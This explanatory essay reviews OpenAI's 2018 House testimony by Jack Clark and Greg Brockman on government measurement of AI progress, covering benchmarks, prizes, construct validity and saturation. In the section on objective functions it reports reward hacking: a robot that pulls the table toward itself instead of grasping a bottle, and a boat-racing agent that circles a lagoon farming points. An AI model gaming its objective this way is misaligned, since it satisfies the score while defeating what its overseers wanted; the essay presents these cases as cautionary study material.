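# OpenAI's 2018 testimony to Congress on artificial general intelligence and measuring AI progress

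## Who testified, when, and to which committee

Two OpenAI representatives testified before different committees of the US House of Representatives in 2018. Jack Clark, its Strategy and Communications Director, testified on 18 April, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, testified on 26 June. The committees had set them different questions, but both men's central request was that the federal government measure AI progress itself. Only Brockman built his case around artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

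### The two hearings of 2018

Clark testified before the Subcommittee on Information Technology, part of the House committee that oversees how the federal government runs. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired the subcommittee, and Robin Kelly of Illinois was its senior Democrat. In the official transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018), Hurd introduces the session as the last in a series on AI. At the first of the two earlier hearings, on 14 February, the subcommittee heard from four experts from companies and universities. At the second, on 7 March, officials described how their agencies research, buy and use AI.

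Committee staff described the purpose of the April session on its web page, also published as House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018). Members were to examine how government and the private sector might each address the challenges of AI, and to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a government role in matters such as bias, privacy and global competitiveness. This suited OpenAI's witness, who had come to propose a specific task for government.

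Clark testified alongside three others. Gary Shapiro, president of the Consumer Technology Association, represented 2,200 companies and favored light regulation. Terah Lyons ran the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies had founded with civil-society and academic groups to develop good practice. Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity researcher and postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, focused on privacy. During questions, Shapiro and Buchanan both supported Clark's idea of measuring AI progress.

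Brockman testified in June at a joint hearing of the House Science Committee's subcommittees on Research and Technology, chaired by Barbara Comstock of Virginia, and on Energy, chaired by Randy Weber of Texas. According to the staff memorandum, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2018), members wanted to understand the state of the technology and how narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a few, differs from general AI. They also wanted to look at research towards AGI and its "game-changing potential and implications". AGI, OpenAI's own preoccupation, was therefore already on the agenda when Brockman testified. By contrast, Clark's written testimony two months earlier uses the term only in a company document attached at the end.

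The other two witnesses in June were Tim Persons and Fei-Fei Li. Persons was chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes and assesses new technologies for Congress. He came to present the GAO's recent assessment of AI. Li directed Stanford's AI laboratory and was a chief scientist at Google Cloud, but she testified as co-founder and chair of AI4ALL, a non-profit that introduces AI research to high-school students from under-represented groups. Comstock explained at the start of the session that a medical emergency had kept away a fourth planned witness, Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University (official transcript, House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). His written testimony still went into the record, and he later answered members' questions in writing.

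### The hearing of June 2019

Clark testified to the full Science Committee a year later. By then he was OpenAI's Policy Director, and the committee had a new chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas.

| Date | Body | Hearing | OpenAI's witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2018 | Oversight and Government Reform Committee, Subcommittee on Information Technology | Game Changers: Artificial Intelligence Part III, Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy | Jack Clark, Strategy and Communications Director |
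| 26 June 2018 | Science Committee, Subcommittees on Research and Technology and on Energy | Artificial Intelligence: With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility | Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer |
| 26 June 2019 | Full Science Committee | Artificial Intelligence: Societal and Ethical Implications | Jack Clark, Policy Director |

The June events of 2018 and 2019 are easily confused. Both took place on 26 June in room 2318, with the same parent committee and main title, and each had one witness from OpenAI, Brockman in 2018 and Clark in 2019. Clark's name also appears in Brockman's written testimony, in a footnote citing an OpenAI post about malicious uses of AI. Clark was not a witness on 26 June 2018, so any account that has him addressing the Science Committee that day has either the wrong witness or the wrong year.

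The 2019 hearing also had a different panel and subject. Clark testified alongside Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Much of the discussion concerned discrimination by systems already in use, which shaped Clark's request for government testing.

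### Written statements, spoken statements and answers

A congressional witness leaves behind several kinds of text, which carry different weight. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) describes the usual procedure. Witnesses generally file written testimony in advance, frequently 24 to 48 hours before the hearing, and staff may use it to draft questions. At the hearing, the witness summarizes it briefly, for which Hurd allowed five minutes. Each member may then question each witness for five minutes. The transcript must be verbatim or close to it, so speakers may later correct their grammar but not change the substance of what they said.

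The written statement is the best guide to a settled position, because the witness has had time to prepare it, can cite sources, and is usually presenting an organisation's view as well as a personal one. In April, nearly all the practical detail was in the written statement. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) suggested that Congress might empower one agency to be the country's "pre-eminent measurer of AI", and thought the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a logical choice. He said that NIST, the US agency for measurement and technical standards, was already developing some standards and metrics for AI. He also asked whether it might be worth reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technology from 1972 until it lost its funding in 1995. Clark credited it with more than 700 reports.

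In his opening remarks, Clark called for "a kind of measurement moonshot", a phrase that is not in his written statement, and did not mention NIST or the OTA. Witnesses have only five minutes to speak, so the remarks probably reflect what he most wanted members to remember, but they are not a reliable guide to his whole proposal. The plain-text transcript omits the written statements, so anyone who reads only that version will miss the two agencies' place in the proposal.

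Shortening written testimony for speech can also change its meaning slightly. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman wrote that it would be unwise to be too confident "in either direction" about whether the coming growth in computing power would be enough for AGI. Aloud, he told members that "we can't confidently rule it out", which is compatible with the written statement but omits its equal warning against expecting AGI.

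Members choose what to ask, so a witness may have to improvise a position on a subject he had not planned to address. Clark was answering a question about cyberattacks from Gerald Connolly of Virginia when he said that government measurement could serve as "a kind of early warning system". He gave his views on export controls because Darrell Issa of California asked about them. When Hurd asked how to pick the winner of a competition to reduce Medicare overpayments, Clark proposed measuring how long a person takes to get through the system, and admitted that he was "thinking through it on the spot". Such remarks show a witness's instincts and probably should not be treated as worked-out policy.

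Brockman said in his written testimony that OpenAI had taken part in a GAO-led study of AI the year before. But when Daniel Lipinski of Illinois asked him why his view of AGI differed from the GAO's report, Brockman replied that he did not know the report well enough to comment on it directly.

At the 2018 hearings, Hurd put all his witnesses under oath, as his committee's rules required, whereas Comstock went straight from introductions to testimony. Most House committees rarely swear witnesses in, according to the Congressional Research Service. The difference is of limited importance because an oath gives some protection against false statements of fact but little against bad forecasts, and the most disputed claims of 2018 were forecasts.

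### What OpenAI was in 2018

OpenAI was then a non-profit. Clark described it that way in April, as did VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018) the day before Brockman testified. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) reports that it began in 2015 with money from Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and others. Brockman said it had three arms, which worked on AI capabilities, AI safety and policy.

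OpenAI had no commercial product when Brockman testified in 2018. OpenAI (2020) dates its first to June 2020, when it released a service that let outside developers build applications on its language model. In 2018 its best-known work was a system that played the video game Dota 2. The day before Brockman testified, OpenAI announced a new version that had reached semi-professional level in the full five-a-side game.

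That system, like nearly everything the two men discussed, was a neural network, a program made of many simple calculating units loosely inspired by brain cells. The connections between the units have adjustable strengths. Programmers give the network examples rather than rules for what a cat looks like, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the strengths to improve its answers. Brockman told members that the technique in its current form dated from the 1980s, when computers could run only tiny networks. By 2012 they were fast enough for a team that included Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, to beat every other method at sorting images into categories.

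Researchers knew that the 2012 network was better because they had a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing systems and tracking progress from year to year. The best accuracy on the benchmark Brockman cited rose from 75% in 2011 to around 98% in 2017, compared with around 95% for people. Clark used much the same example in April.

OpenAI had also just published its Charter, a short statement of principles that it describes as the result of two years of refining its strategy. The Next Web covered it on 10 April in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). On 18 April Clark attached the Charter's full text to his testimony, and in June Brockman told members that he had a copy in front of him. In the Charter, OpenAI said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It promised that if another project with good values and a serious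 concern for safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping that project.

OpenAI was a non-profit without products, but it was not a disinterested party, because it intended to build AGI itself. In the same Charter, OpenAI wrote that policy work alone would not be enough, that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities, and that it expected to need "substantial resources". On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a new entity, OpenAI LP, and said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever explained that OpenAI had adopted the new legal structure in particular to raise more capital.

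The main reason to distinguish the June 2018 testimony from the June 2019 testimony is that OpenAI changed in between. Brockman represented a non-profit laboratory, while Clark represented an organisation that had just restructured to attract investors. Clark's description of OpenAI changed accordingly. In April 2018 he had called it "a non-profit artificial intelligence research company". In his 2019 written testimony, which CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, has published, he called it "an artificial intelligence research and development company".

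### The two witnesses

Brockman studied at Harvard and then at MIT, dropped out to help launch the online payments company Stripe, and saw it grow from four people to 250 before he left to work on AI. Before testifying to the House, he had addressed a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz at a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", according to *Statement of Greg Brockman*.

Clark started as a reporter, covering distributed systems (many computers working as one) for The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg. According to CSET's *Jack Clark*, he was the world's only reporter on each of those beats. He then joined OpenAI, was its Policy Director by 2019, and later co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief rivals. He also writes a weekly newsletter on AI research and sat on the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024,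 according to *About*, the biography on his website. That page still lists his former title, Head of Policy at Anthropic. On 11 March 2026, the company put him in charge of a new research unit, the Anthropic Institute, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). His title there is Head of Public Benefit, and Anthropic lists forecasting AI progress among the unit's current efforts.

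When he testified in 2018, Clark was also helping to produce the AI Index, a yearly collection of otherwise scattered data on AI that began in 2017 as part of a long-running Stanford study. He told the subcommittee that, according to the Index, the number of US job openings on the website Indeed that required AI skills was 4.5 times what it had been in 2013. He also said that working on the Index had taught him that many of the basic inputs for measuring AI were not being collected.

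## What Clark and Brockman meant by measuring AI

Clark and Brockman both asked the government to measure AI, but neither defined "measure." Clark used the word for at least four activities, from compiling statistics to offering prizes. Brockman was mainly interested in progress towards AGI, but he recommended many of the same activities when a member of Congress pressed him for details. A government could do any one of these activities well and still lack what the others provide.

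### The four gaps

Clark's proposal grew out of his work on the AI Index. He sat on its steering committee with researchers from Stanford, SRI International and MIT, according to MIT IDE, a research centre whose director was another member. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) sorted its main figures into two groups: "volume of activity", which included conference attendance and venture capital investment, and "technical performance", which included how well computers could understand images or prove theorems. The Irish Times reported its claim that people were "flying blind" when they talked and made decisions about AI. VentureBeat pointed out that the report left out markets outside the United States and government spending on research.

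In his written testimony, Clark gave Congress four examples of what was missing:

- Companies developing self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret, because they regarded them as proprietary.
- Robotics researchers had no standard environments in which to test their work.
- There was little information, for individual states or for whole countries, about where governments and companies were using AI.
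- There was little coordinated assessment of whether AI was ready for areas such as health care.

These gaps have different causes. The self-driving figures already existed, but only the companies had them. Robotics results were hard to compare because there was no common test. Finding out where organisations use AI would take a survey. Clark found that health care mainly lacked coordination.

Clark had no real remedy for the car companies' secrecy. The obvious one would be a legal duty to disclose, which he did not ask for in 2018. A public contest only tests a prototype on a set course, so it can't show how often a company's cars fail on ordinary roads.

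DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence services, already assessed particular aspects of AI by funding research and holding competitions. The GAO and the Congressional Research Service were also studying the subject. Clark wanted something larger, more permanent and less scattered than these efforts.

### Clark's remedies

Clark's most concrete request was for more competitions. One model was DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in automated computer attack and defence. Another was xView, a set of satellite images released in 2018 with a competition to analyse them. It came from DIUx, a Pentagon unit that works with commercial technology firms. Clark suggested new contests in robot manufacturing, drone navigation and control, and the safety and predictability of AI systems.

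The other proposals were less specific. He wanted long-term funding for measurement and analysis, which "could include" making one agency, perhaps NIST, the lead. He called reviving the OTA one of several "even more unconventional ideas", and thought the old office was a useful template whether or not Congress brought it back. He also called for a "concerted cross-agency effort", in which agencies would measure and forecast the aspects of AI that mattered most in their own fields, as well as those that constituents often raised with their representatives. AI's effect on the economy and workers was to be a priority.

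A single lead agency could be compatible with an effort spread across many agencies. For instance, NIST could develop the methods and a health agency could apply them in hospitals. Clark did not say who would do what, and he gave no budget, staff numbers or deadline for his recommendations. They are probably best read as options for members of Congress to choose from.

In his opening remarks he summed this up as a "measurement moonshot". He said hearings were useful, but the country needed something larger so that policymakers and citizens could see where the technology was going and where new threats and opportunities would come from. The phrase conveys the scale he had in mind, but it doesn't suit the work very well, because measurement is useful only if it continues, and the original moonshot ended when astronauts returned from the Moon.

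The transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform shows that "moonshot" also came to mean a contest during the afternoon. When Hurd asked what the competition for AI should be, Clark answered that there should be "a whole bunch" of moonshots, one or more for every part of government. The veterans' department could hold one on health care, and the Environmental Protection Agency one on predicting environmental decline in areas hit by extreme weather.

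Clark's fellow witnesses also supported measurement, but they had different programmes in mind. Shapiro praised Clark for suggesting "big goals" and gave the example of halving road deaths by a set date. Buchanan wanted to measure how well American companies store and secure personal data.

Clark used the phrase "early warning system" in his answer to Connolly about cyberattacks, and it describes a more demanding task. He said it was not yet clear whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, so he wanted competitions and government measurement of these capabilities as they developed. If a new capability was about to cause something "really bad", he wanted an agency to warn people in time to make rules before the harm occurred.

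A yearly collection of statistics could not give warning of a specific danger. Someone has to test for that danger often enough to catch a sudden change, and people need to agree beforehand on which result should cause alarm and who has to act on it. Clark described testing and reporting the results, but he did not describe a threshold for alarm or a response.

### Four activities under one word

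| Activity | Question it answers | Clark's example |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the field | How fast are AI systems improving, and who uses them? | The rise in image-recognition accuracy since 2012 |
| Evaluating one system | Is this system good enough for this use? | Testing a city's speech-recognition service on its least represented residents |
| Offering prizes | What can competitors achieve when they aim at a stated goal? | The Cyber Grand Challenge and xView |
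| Forecasting social effects | What will AI do to jobs and the economy? | The jobs a region loses to a new industrial robot |

The speech-recognition example shows why tracking the field cannot replace an evaluation, meaning a test of one particular system. Clark imagined a city that uses AI to answer calls to its public information line. People with a common American accent will be well represented in the data, so the city should test the system on the residents who are least represented. That would "almost invariably" reveal something to improve, he told Hurd. The city can run this test itself, without NIST or a moonshot. A national accuracy figure of 98% would not help the city, because the 2% of calls with errors might all come from the same callers.

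Prizes differ from the other activities because their purpose is to change what they measure. Clark wrote that new competitions would "catalyze progress" and lead to commercial products. He told the subcommittee that DARPA had wanted to know how good self-driving cars were, and that the competitions it held "enabled the self-driving car industry". Route Fifty, a news site for state and local officials, reported that those contests took place in 2004 and 2005 and helped make the technology viable. Neither account proves that driverless cars would have come later without the contests.

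A contest meant to give early warning of a dangerous capability can also speed up its development. A government that offers a prize for automated hacking will learn how good the technology is, but will probably also make it better. Clark did not discuss this problem, although he warned elsewhere in his testimony that the same AI technology can serve both harmless and harmful ends. His proposed contest in safety and predictability largely avoids the problem, because faster progress in those areas is desirable.

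Contest results are also unusual statistics because they show what the best-prepared team can do at a task the organisers chose. That performance may be far ahead of anything in everyday use, or behind what a company could do if it saw a reason to enter.

### The industrial robot

Kelly asked what the country should invest in now to help people likely to lose their jobs. Clark replied that he couldn't tell her what would happen if he dropped a new industrial robot into a manufacturing region. He had "an intuition" that some jobs would be lost, but no good economic model of how many. Without such predictions, he said, the government could not direct retraining money to the places where it would make a large difference.

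The forecasts that Clark cited in writing illustrate the problem:

| Forecaster | Year | Jobs destroyed | Jobs created | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 2020 | 7 million | 2 million | Loss of 5 million |
| Gartner | 2020 | 1.8 million | 2.3 million | Gain of 0.5 million |
| McKinsey | 2030 | 400–800 million | 555–890 million | Between a loss of 245 million and a gain of 490 million |

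The two forecasts for 2020 disagree about whether AI would add or remove jobs, and McKinsey's ranges are wide enough to allow either. Clark thought the estimates, despite their differences, made it clear that AI would cause significant disruption, but it seems safer to conclude that nobody knew how AI would affect jobs.

Measuring AI would have only partly answered Kelly's question. To predict the robot's effect, an economist would need to know what it can do and how many local firms will install it. Those are facts about AI, and the number of installations is the kind of deployment data that Clark said was missing. But the economist would also need information that no benchmark supplies: how many people now do that work, whether cheaper production would let the firms expand and hire for other tasks, and whether the people who lost their jobs could find others nearby.

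At the June hearing, Persons of the GAO therefore suggested a different agency, the Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, he told members that "nobody really knows" what AI will do to employment, and that the experts the GAO consulted wanted more specific data. The bureau already collects labour market figures and might only need to change some of its questions.

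Li, who had just spent days with her mother in an intensive care unit, said that a nurse there performs hundreds of different tasks in a single shift. AI might take over some of them, such as typing up patients' charts, without replacing the nurse. A survey that counted only whole jobs gained or lost would miss most of that change.

### Medicare overpayments, a water bottle and a boat race

Hurd asked Clark how he would grade a competition in which fifty teams had secure access to Medicare data and tried to solve the problem of overpayments. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves older Americans.

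Clark began by warning that if you pick the wrong goal, you will "mindlessly work towards" it. A formula called the "objective function" sets an AI system's goal by scoring its behaviour. Training adjusts the system to raise the score, so it learns whatever the formula rewards, even if its designers wanted something else.

Clark then improvised a doubtful goal himself, which shows how easy the mistake is to make, even for someone who has just warned against it. Hurd had asked about overpayments, but Clark suggested measuring how long it takes a person to get through the system. A team could do very well on that measure by approving every claim at once, which would make overpayments soar. Clark couldn't think of "anything too bad" that would happen, though he advised Hurd to measure and analyse the idea before setting the goal.

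Clark gave a better illustration later in the hearing, when Hurd asked about using algorithms to predict who will commit a crime. OpenAI had trained a robot to reach towards a water bottle, and the researchers expected it to grab the bottle and lift it. Instead the robot learned to pull the table towards itself with the bottle on it, which fulfilled the objective but not in the way they wanted. Anyone in the laboratory could see the table move, but Clark said there would be no easy way to find out that something similar had happened in a system that predicts crime, and by the time anyone did, it would have affected someone's life.

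Brockman gave a similar example in his written answers to members, which the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology printed with the June transcript. OpenAI had trained a system to maximize its score in a boat-racing game, assuming that the best way to score was to finish the race quickly. The system found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same targets each time they reappeared, while its boat caught fire and crashed into others. Brockman wrote that the designers had wanted a high score "consistent with the spirit of the game", which is much harder to write into a formula.

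The same applies to Hurd's contest. The teams would understand what Medicare wanted, but the prize would go to the highest score. A better test might use claims that auditors had already checked, and award points for each overpayment a team found and deduct them for each valid claim it flagged. Even this would reward teams only for finding the kinds of overpayment that auditors already knew how to spot.

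In 2025 Medicare held a contest similar to the one Hurd had imagined, but focused on fraud rather than overpayments in general. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, wanted explainable AI that could find suspicious patterns in claims while keeping people "meaningfully in the loop" (CMS's *Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off Competition*). CMS gave the finalists claims from a random 5% sample of Medicare patients, under agreements that restricted their use of the data. Ten competitors took part, and Milliman, an actuarial firm, won with a model that produces a single risk score and the reasons behind it (Hooper Lundy's *CMS Announces Winner of AI Fraud Detection Competition*).

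An outside panel reviewed the entries and made recommendations, so CMS did not choose the winner by formula alone. CMS had good reason for caution. It accepted that detecting a pattern is not enough to establish fraud, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS launches ‘chili cook-off’ AI competition to tackle Medicare fraud*. An earlier Medicare contest also relied partly on human judgement. Finalists had to show how they would explain their predictions to clinicians, and accuracy was only one of several criteria (CMS (2021)).

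Having a panel of experts judge a prize makes it safer, because they have a good chance of noticing when a team has met the stated goal without doing the intended task. But it also makes the prize a poorer measure of progress, because the panel's verdict can't easily be compared with that of another panel five years later.

### Brockman's version

Near the end of his opening remarks in June, Brockman told members of Congress that OpenAI's "primary recommendation" was to start measuring progress in the field, so that policymakers could plan for AGI using forecasts instead of intuition. In his written testimony, he recommended "neither panic nor a lack of caution". He wanted governments to put more resources into finding out where the field stood, how quickly progress was accelerating and what obstacles lay ahead.

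Brockman's aim was narrower than Clark's proposal, but also more ambitious. The gaps Clark described concerned cars, robots and hospitals, where the systems existed and somebody could in principle test them. Brockman wanted to know when capabilities that did not yet exist were likely to arrive. The example he gave Comstock was OpenAI's own study of the growth in compute, the amount of calculation used to train AI systems. "We need more of that," he said. But compute is an input to training, and measuring it does not by itself show what the trained systems can do.

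Jerry McNerney of California asked Brockman whether he had a model of what a measure of AI progress would look like, and Brockman said he did. He added that no new agencies were needed, that he was encouraged by talk of giving NIST responsibility for these problems, and that the GAO and DIUx were already working on them. The government could also provide standard environments for testing robots and hold competitions on problems that particular agencies wanted to solve.

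These were sensible suggestions, and most of them were also on Clark's list, but they don't really show how to forecast AGI, which was Brockman's main recommendation. His practical advice was mostly about testing narrow AI. A robotics test site and a satellite-image contest, for example, would provide some information about progress in those two areas. Brockman did not explain how anyone would combine such results into a forecast of AGI, and he offered no benchmark for AGI itself.

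His rejection of new agencies fits Clark's preference for NIST but is harder to reconcile with the idea of reviving the OTA. Bill Foster of Illinois, a former particle physicist who had used neural networks in the 1990s, raised that idea in June, when he told the witnesses that he was trying to bring the office back. He said the GAO had assembled a good group of AI experts, but Congress was getting the report a year later, when their opinions were already a little dated. Foster asked whether any of the witnesses thought Congress had enough technical capacity for such issues. Weber, who was in the chair, interrupted to say that he could answer that, and the discussion moved on before Brockman gave a view.

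Brockman also did not return to the recommendation in his written answers after the hearing, but none of the questions to him were about it, so this is no sign that he had changed his mind. He did mention parts of the idea for other purposes. In his answers to Jacky Rosen of Nevada, he recommended prizes as a way of attracting people to AI research and said that developers should routinely test for bias, fairness and interpretability at every stage, from research to deployment. He also thought that governments might create datasets that represented their whole populations, because organisations such as OpenAI otherwise depended heavily on whatever data the commercial market produced.

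Brockman added a diplomatic purpose to Clark's proposal. He wrote that countries would need to coordinate in some form over AGI, and that measurement was "the most practical place to start". A government that decides to measure AI has to hire people to do it. Those people will want to compare their figures with other countries' figures, which requires everyone to measure in much the same way. This gives them a strong reason to talk to their foreign counterparts, and in time they may agree on common standards. Clark had also mentioned global standards, but he expected the United States to define them.

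Brockman's argument is plausible, since technical staff can often cooperate on methods when their governments disagree about much else. But comparable figures also make it easier to see who is ahead, and Brockman had warned that AGI was less likely to turn out well in an adversarial climate. Several members already saw AI development as a race. Debbie Lesko of Arizona asked where the United States ranked, and Brockman replied that it was "possibly top of the list". Weber asked whether losing dominance in AI would put the country in a really bad position, and all three witnesses said yes.

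## Why government should measure AI for itself

Stanford's AI Index had already begun to collect data on AI, so Clark had to explain why the government should collect it too. He never set his argument out step by step, but his written testimony contains four premises:

1. The rate of AI progress sets the conditions in which governments make policy.
2. Much of the data needed to follow that progress is missing, or companies keep it to themselves.
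3. A government that relies on witnesses like Clark cannot check what they tell it.
4. Officials who measure AI for themselves will make better policy.

The first two are factual claims that anyone could have investigated in 2018. The third is also mostly factual, but it depends on who else is available to do the checking. The fourth is a hope. Clark wrote that if more people in government measured AI, more of them would be "able to create smart policy", which is more careful than saying they would create it. He gave no example of measurement improving a law.

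The argument also needs something that Clark left unstated, namely that a government is capable of measuring AI well.

### Progress and missing data

Clark reasoned that AI's capabilities determine its threats and opportunities, so policymakers need to know how fast those capabilities are changing. But a lot of AI policy is about systems people already use. Comstock told the June hearing that her constituents worried about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs. A rule against discrimination in lending would have the same aim whether or not image recognition improved the following year.

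The speed of AI progress still affects how long a rule stays adequate. Clark gave the example of fake video. He wrote that researchers invented the key techniques in 2014, and that by 2017 amateurs could put a famous person's face on a pornographic actor's body with relatively little effort. A legislator drafting an impersonation law in 2014 would have had little reason to think of this. The premise seems right if it means that progress sets some, but not all, of the conditions for policy.

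Brockman supplied an objection to the second premise. When Lesko asked about espionage, he replied that AI had grown out of a few academic laboratories and that researchers still shared their core work "pretty widely". A government could therefore have learned a good deal in 2018 just by reading their research. It would have learned how new methods performed on tests the researchers had chosen, but not how often a particular company's car made mistakes.

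Brockman added that companies were starting to discuss which results were too powerful to share. OpenAI, Clark's employer, said in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its own publishing. Clark's second premise was already true when he wrote it, and OpenAI's plan to publish less would make it more true.

### Who else could check the witnesses

Clark told members that, however well-meaning he and his fellow panelists were, the surest way to get a correct view of a subject was to learn about it yourself. This was unusual advice from a witness, and it makes the charge of self-interest less damaging to this part of his case, because people can accept the argument without trusting him.

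At the June hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Persons told members that general AI was unlikely for decades, if it came at all. A few minutes later, Brockman told them that it might come sooner than people expect. Lipinski asked both men about the difference, but he had no figures of his own to test their answers against.

That doesn't mean the figures had to come from government. The AI Index was independent of it, and two other independent bodies have since taken on much of the work Clark described. One is Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on new models and publishes the results. It is about as candid about the limits of its tests as a public agency could be. Epoch AI explains on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it uses only the 484 of the test's 500 problems that it has validated on its own computers, and it labels the whole benchmark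 "Flawed".

The other is METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Its position is more awkward because some of what it needs belongs to the companies. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, the reviewers did not change their conclusions, and they expect future reviews to have different terms, but this review still took place on the company's conditions.

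Independent bodies can probably measure released models as well as a government can, and perhaps faster. Clark thought the whole task was too large for the AI Index. A government's lasting advantage is that it can make disclosure compulsory by law. Without such a law, an official who tests a model by invitation is in much the same position as METR.

### Pay and computing power

Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, doubted that the government could hire the people it needed. He said in June that it already struggled to compete with private firms for the best cybersecurity specialists and would soon have the same trouble with AI experts. He suggested a scheme like the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which pays for students' degrees in return for military service. The government would pay for training in AI or cybersecurity, and graduates would then have to work for the government for four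 or five years.

Clark's written testimony shows how scarce these people were. The University of California at Berkeley admitted 13 of 474 applicants for doctorates in AI in 2011, and 46 of 2,229 in 2018.

Paul Tonko of New York asked the panel what universities needed to excel in AI. Brockman answered that it was becoming hard for them to compete at all. He said that industry paid far more, and that OpenAI's work on Dota 2 had required a cluster of around 10,000 machines, which a university had no clear way of obtaining. His answer was about universities, but a government agency hiring the same people would face a similar gap in pay.

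The gap in computing power matters less. Weber pointed out at the same hearing that the Energy Department's Summit had just ranked first among the world's supercomputers, so the federal government did not lack machines in 2018. An agency that only tests models also needs much less computing power than a company that trains them.

Foster thought that Congress had caused part of the staffing problem by cutting the number and salaries of its own staff. He said some members would do anything except pay enough to compete for professionals. Brockman was more encouraging, telling Elizabeth Esty of Connecticut that OpenAI had found it "very easy" to turn people with no AI background into productive researchers, because the field was so new that becoming an expert did not take long.

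That is probably less true now, but at least one government has recruited enough people to start. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023 to test advanced models, has studied more than 30 of them, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The objection about pay therefore shows that public measurement is difficult and will sometimes lag, but not that it is impossible.

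### Whether a score measures what its name says

A well-staffed agency can still measure the wrong thing. "Construct validity" is the degree to which a test score is evidence of the ability the test is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step reasoning. It uses school word problems and counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches the correct one. A good score is evidence of multi-step reasoning only if the problems require such reasoning and exact matching detects it.

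They also discuss benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on these questions and still go wrong with larger numbers, so the score would be a poor guide to its general mathematical ability.

Image recognition is a similar case. In April 2018 Clark cited it as a task on which neural networks had overtaken people. Yet in June Brockman told Palmer that researchers could print a patch which, stuck on a stop sign, might make a self-driving car mistake the sign for something else, an error no driver would make. The networks had overtaken people at sorting a particular collection of photographs, a narrower achievement than "image recognition" suggests.

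Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and without these a reader can't tell whether one model's lead over another is more than luck. The reviewers warn that weak benchmarks can lead to policy without good evidence. Their sample came from academic conferences between 2018 and 2024, so it doesn't show whether governments' own tests are any better.

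Even a valid benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest that seem achievable. To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leading models become impossible to tell apart.

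Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions. The formula counts them as 100, the square root, so that a few very large benchmarks don't distort the comparison. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 80%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, R is 2 and the index is about 0.02. If the fifth-best model improves to 88%, the index rises to about 0.8, which counts as high saturation.

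Of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had high or very high saturation. That count calls for some caution, because the five saturation bands depend on how much weight the formula gives to a benchmark's size. When they changed that weight, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although their order changed little. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the benchmarks kept theirs secret. Saturation can be good news, because it may mean that models have mastered the task.

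Saturation is a practical problem either way for a government that wants a continuous record, because someone has to write a harder test and the new scores will not be directly comparable with the old ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) adds that tasks take so much time and money to write and check that it is hard to produce new versions as fast as the models improve.

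#### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly this can happen to a carefully made test. A model is given a description of a fault in real open-source software and must repair it, and hidden tests are then run on the result. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed every problem. Eighteen months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too.

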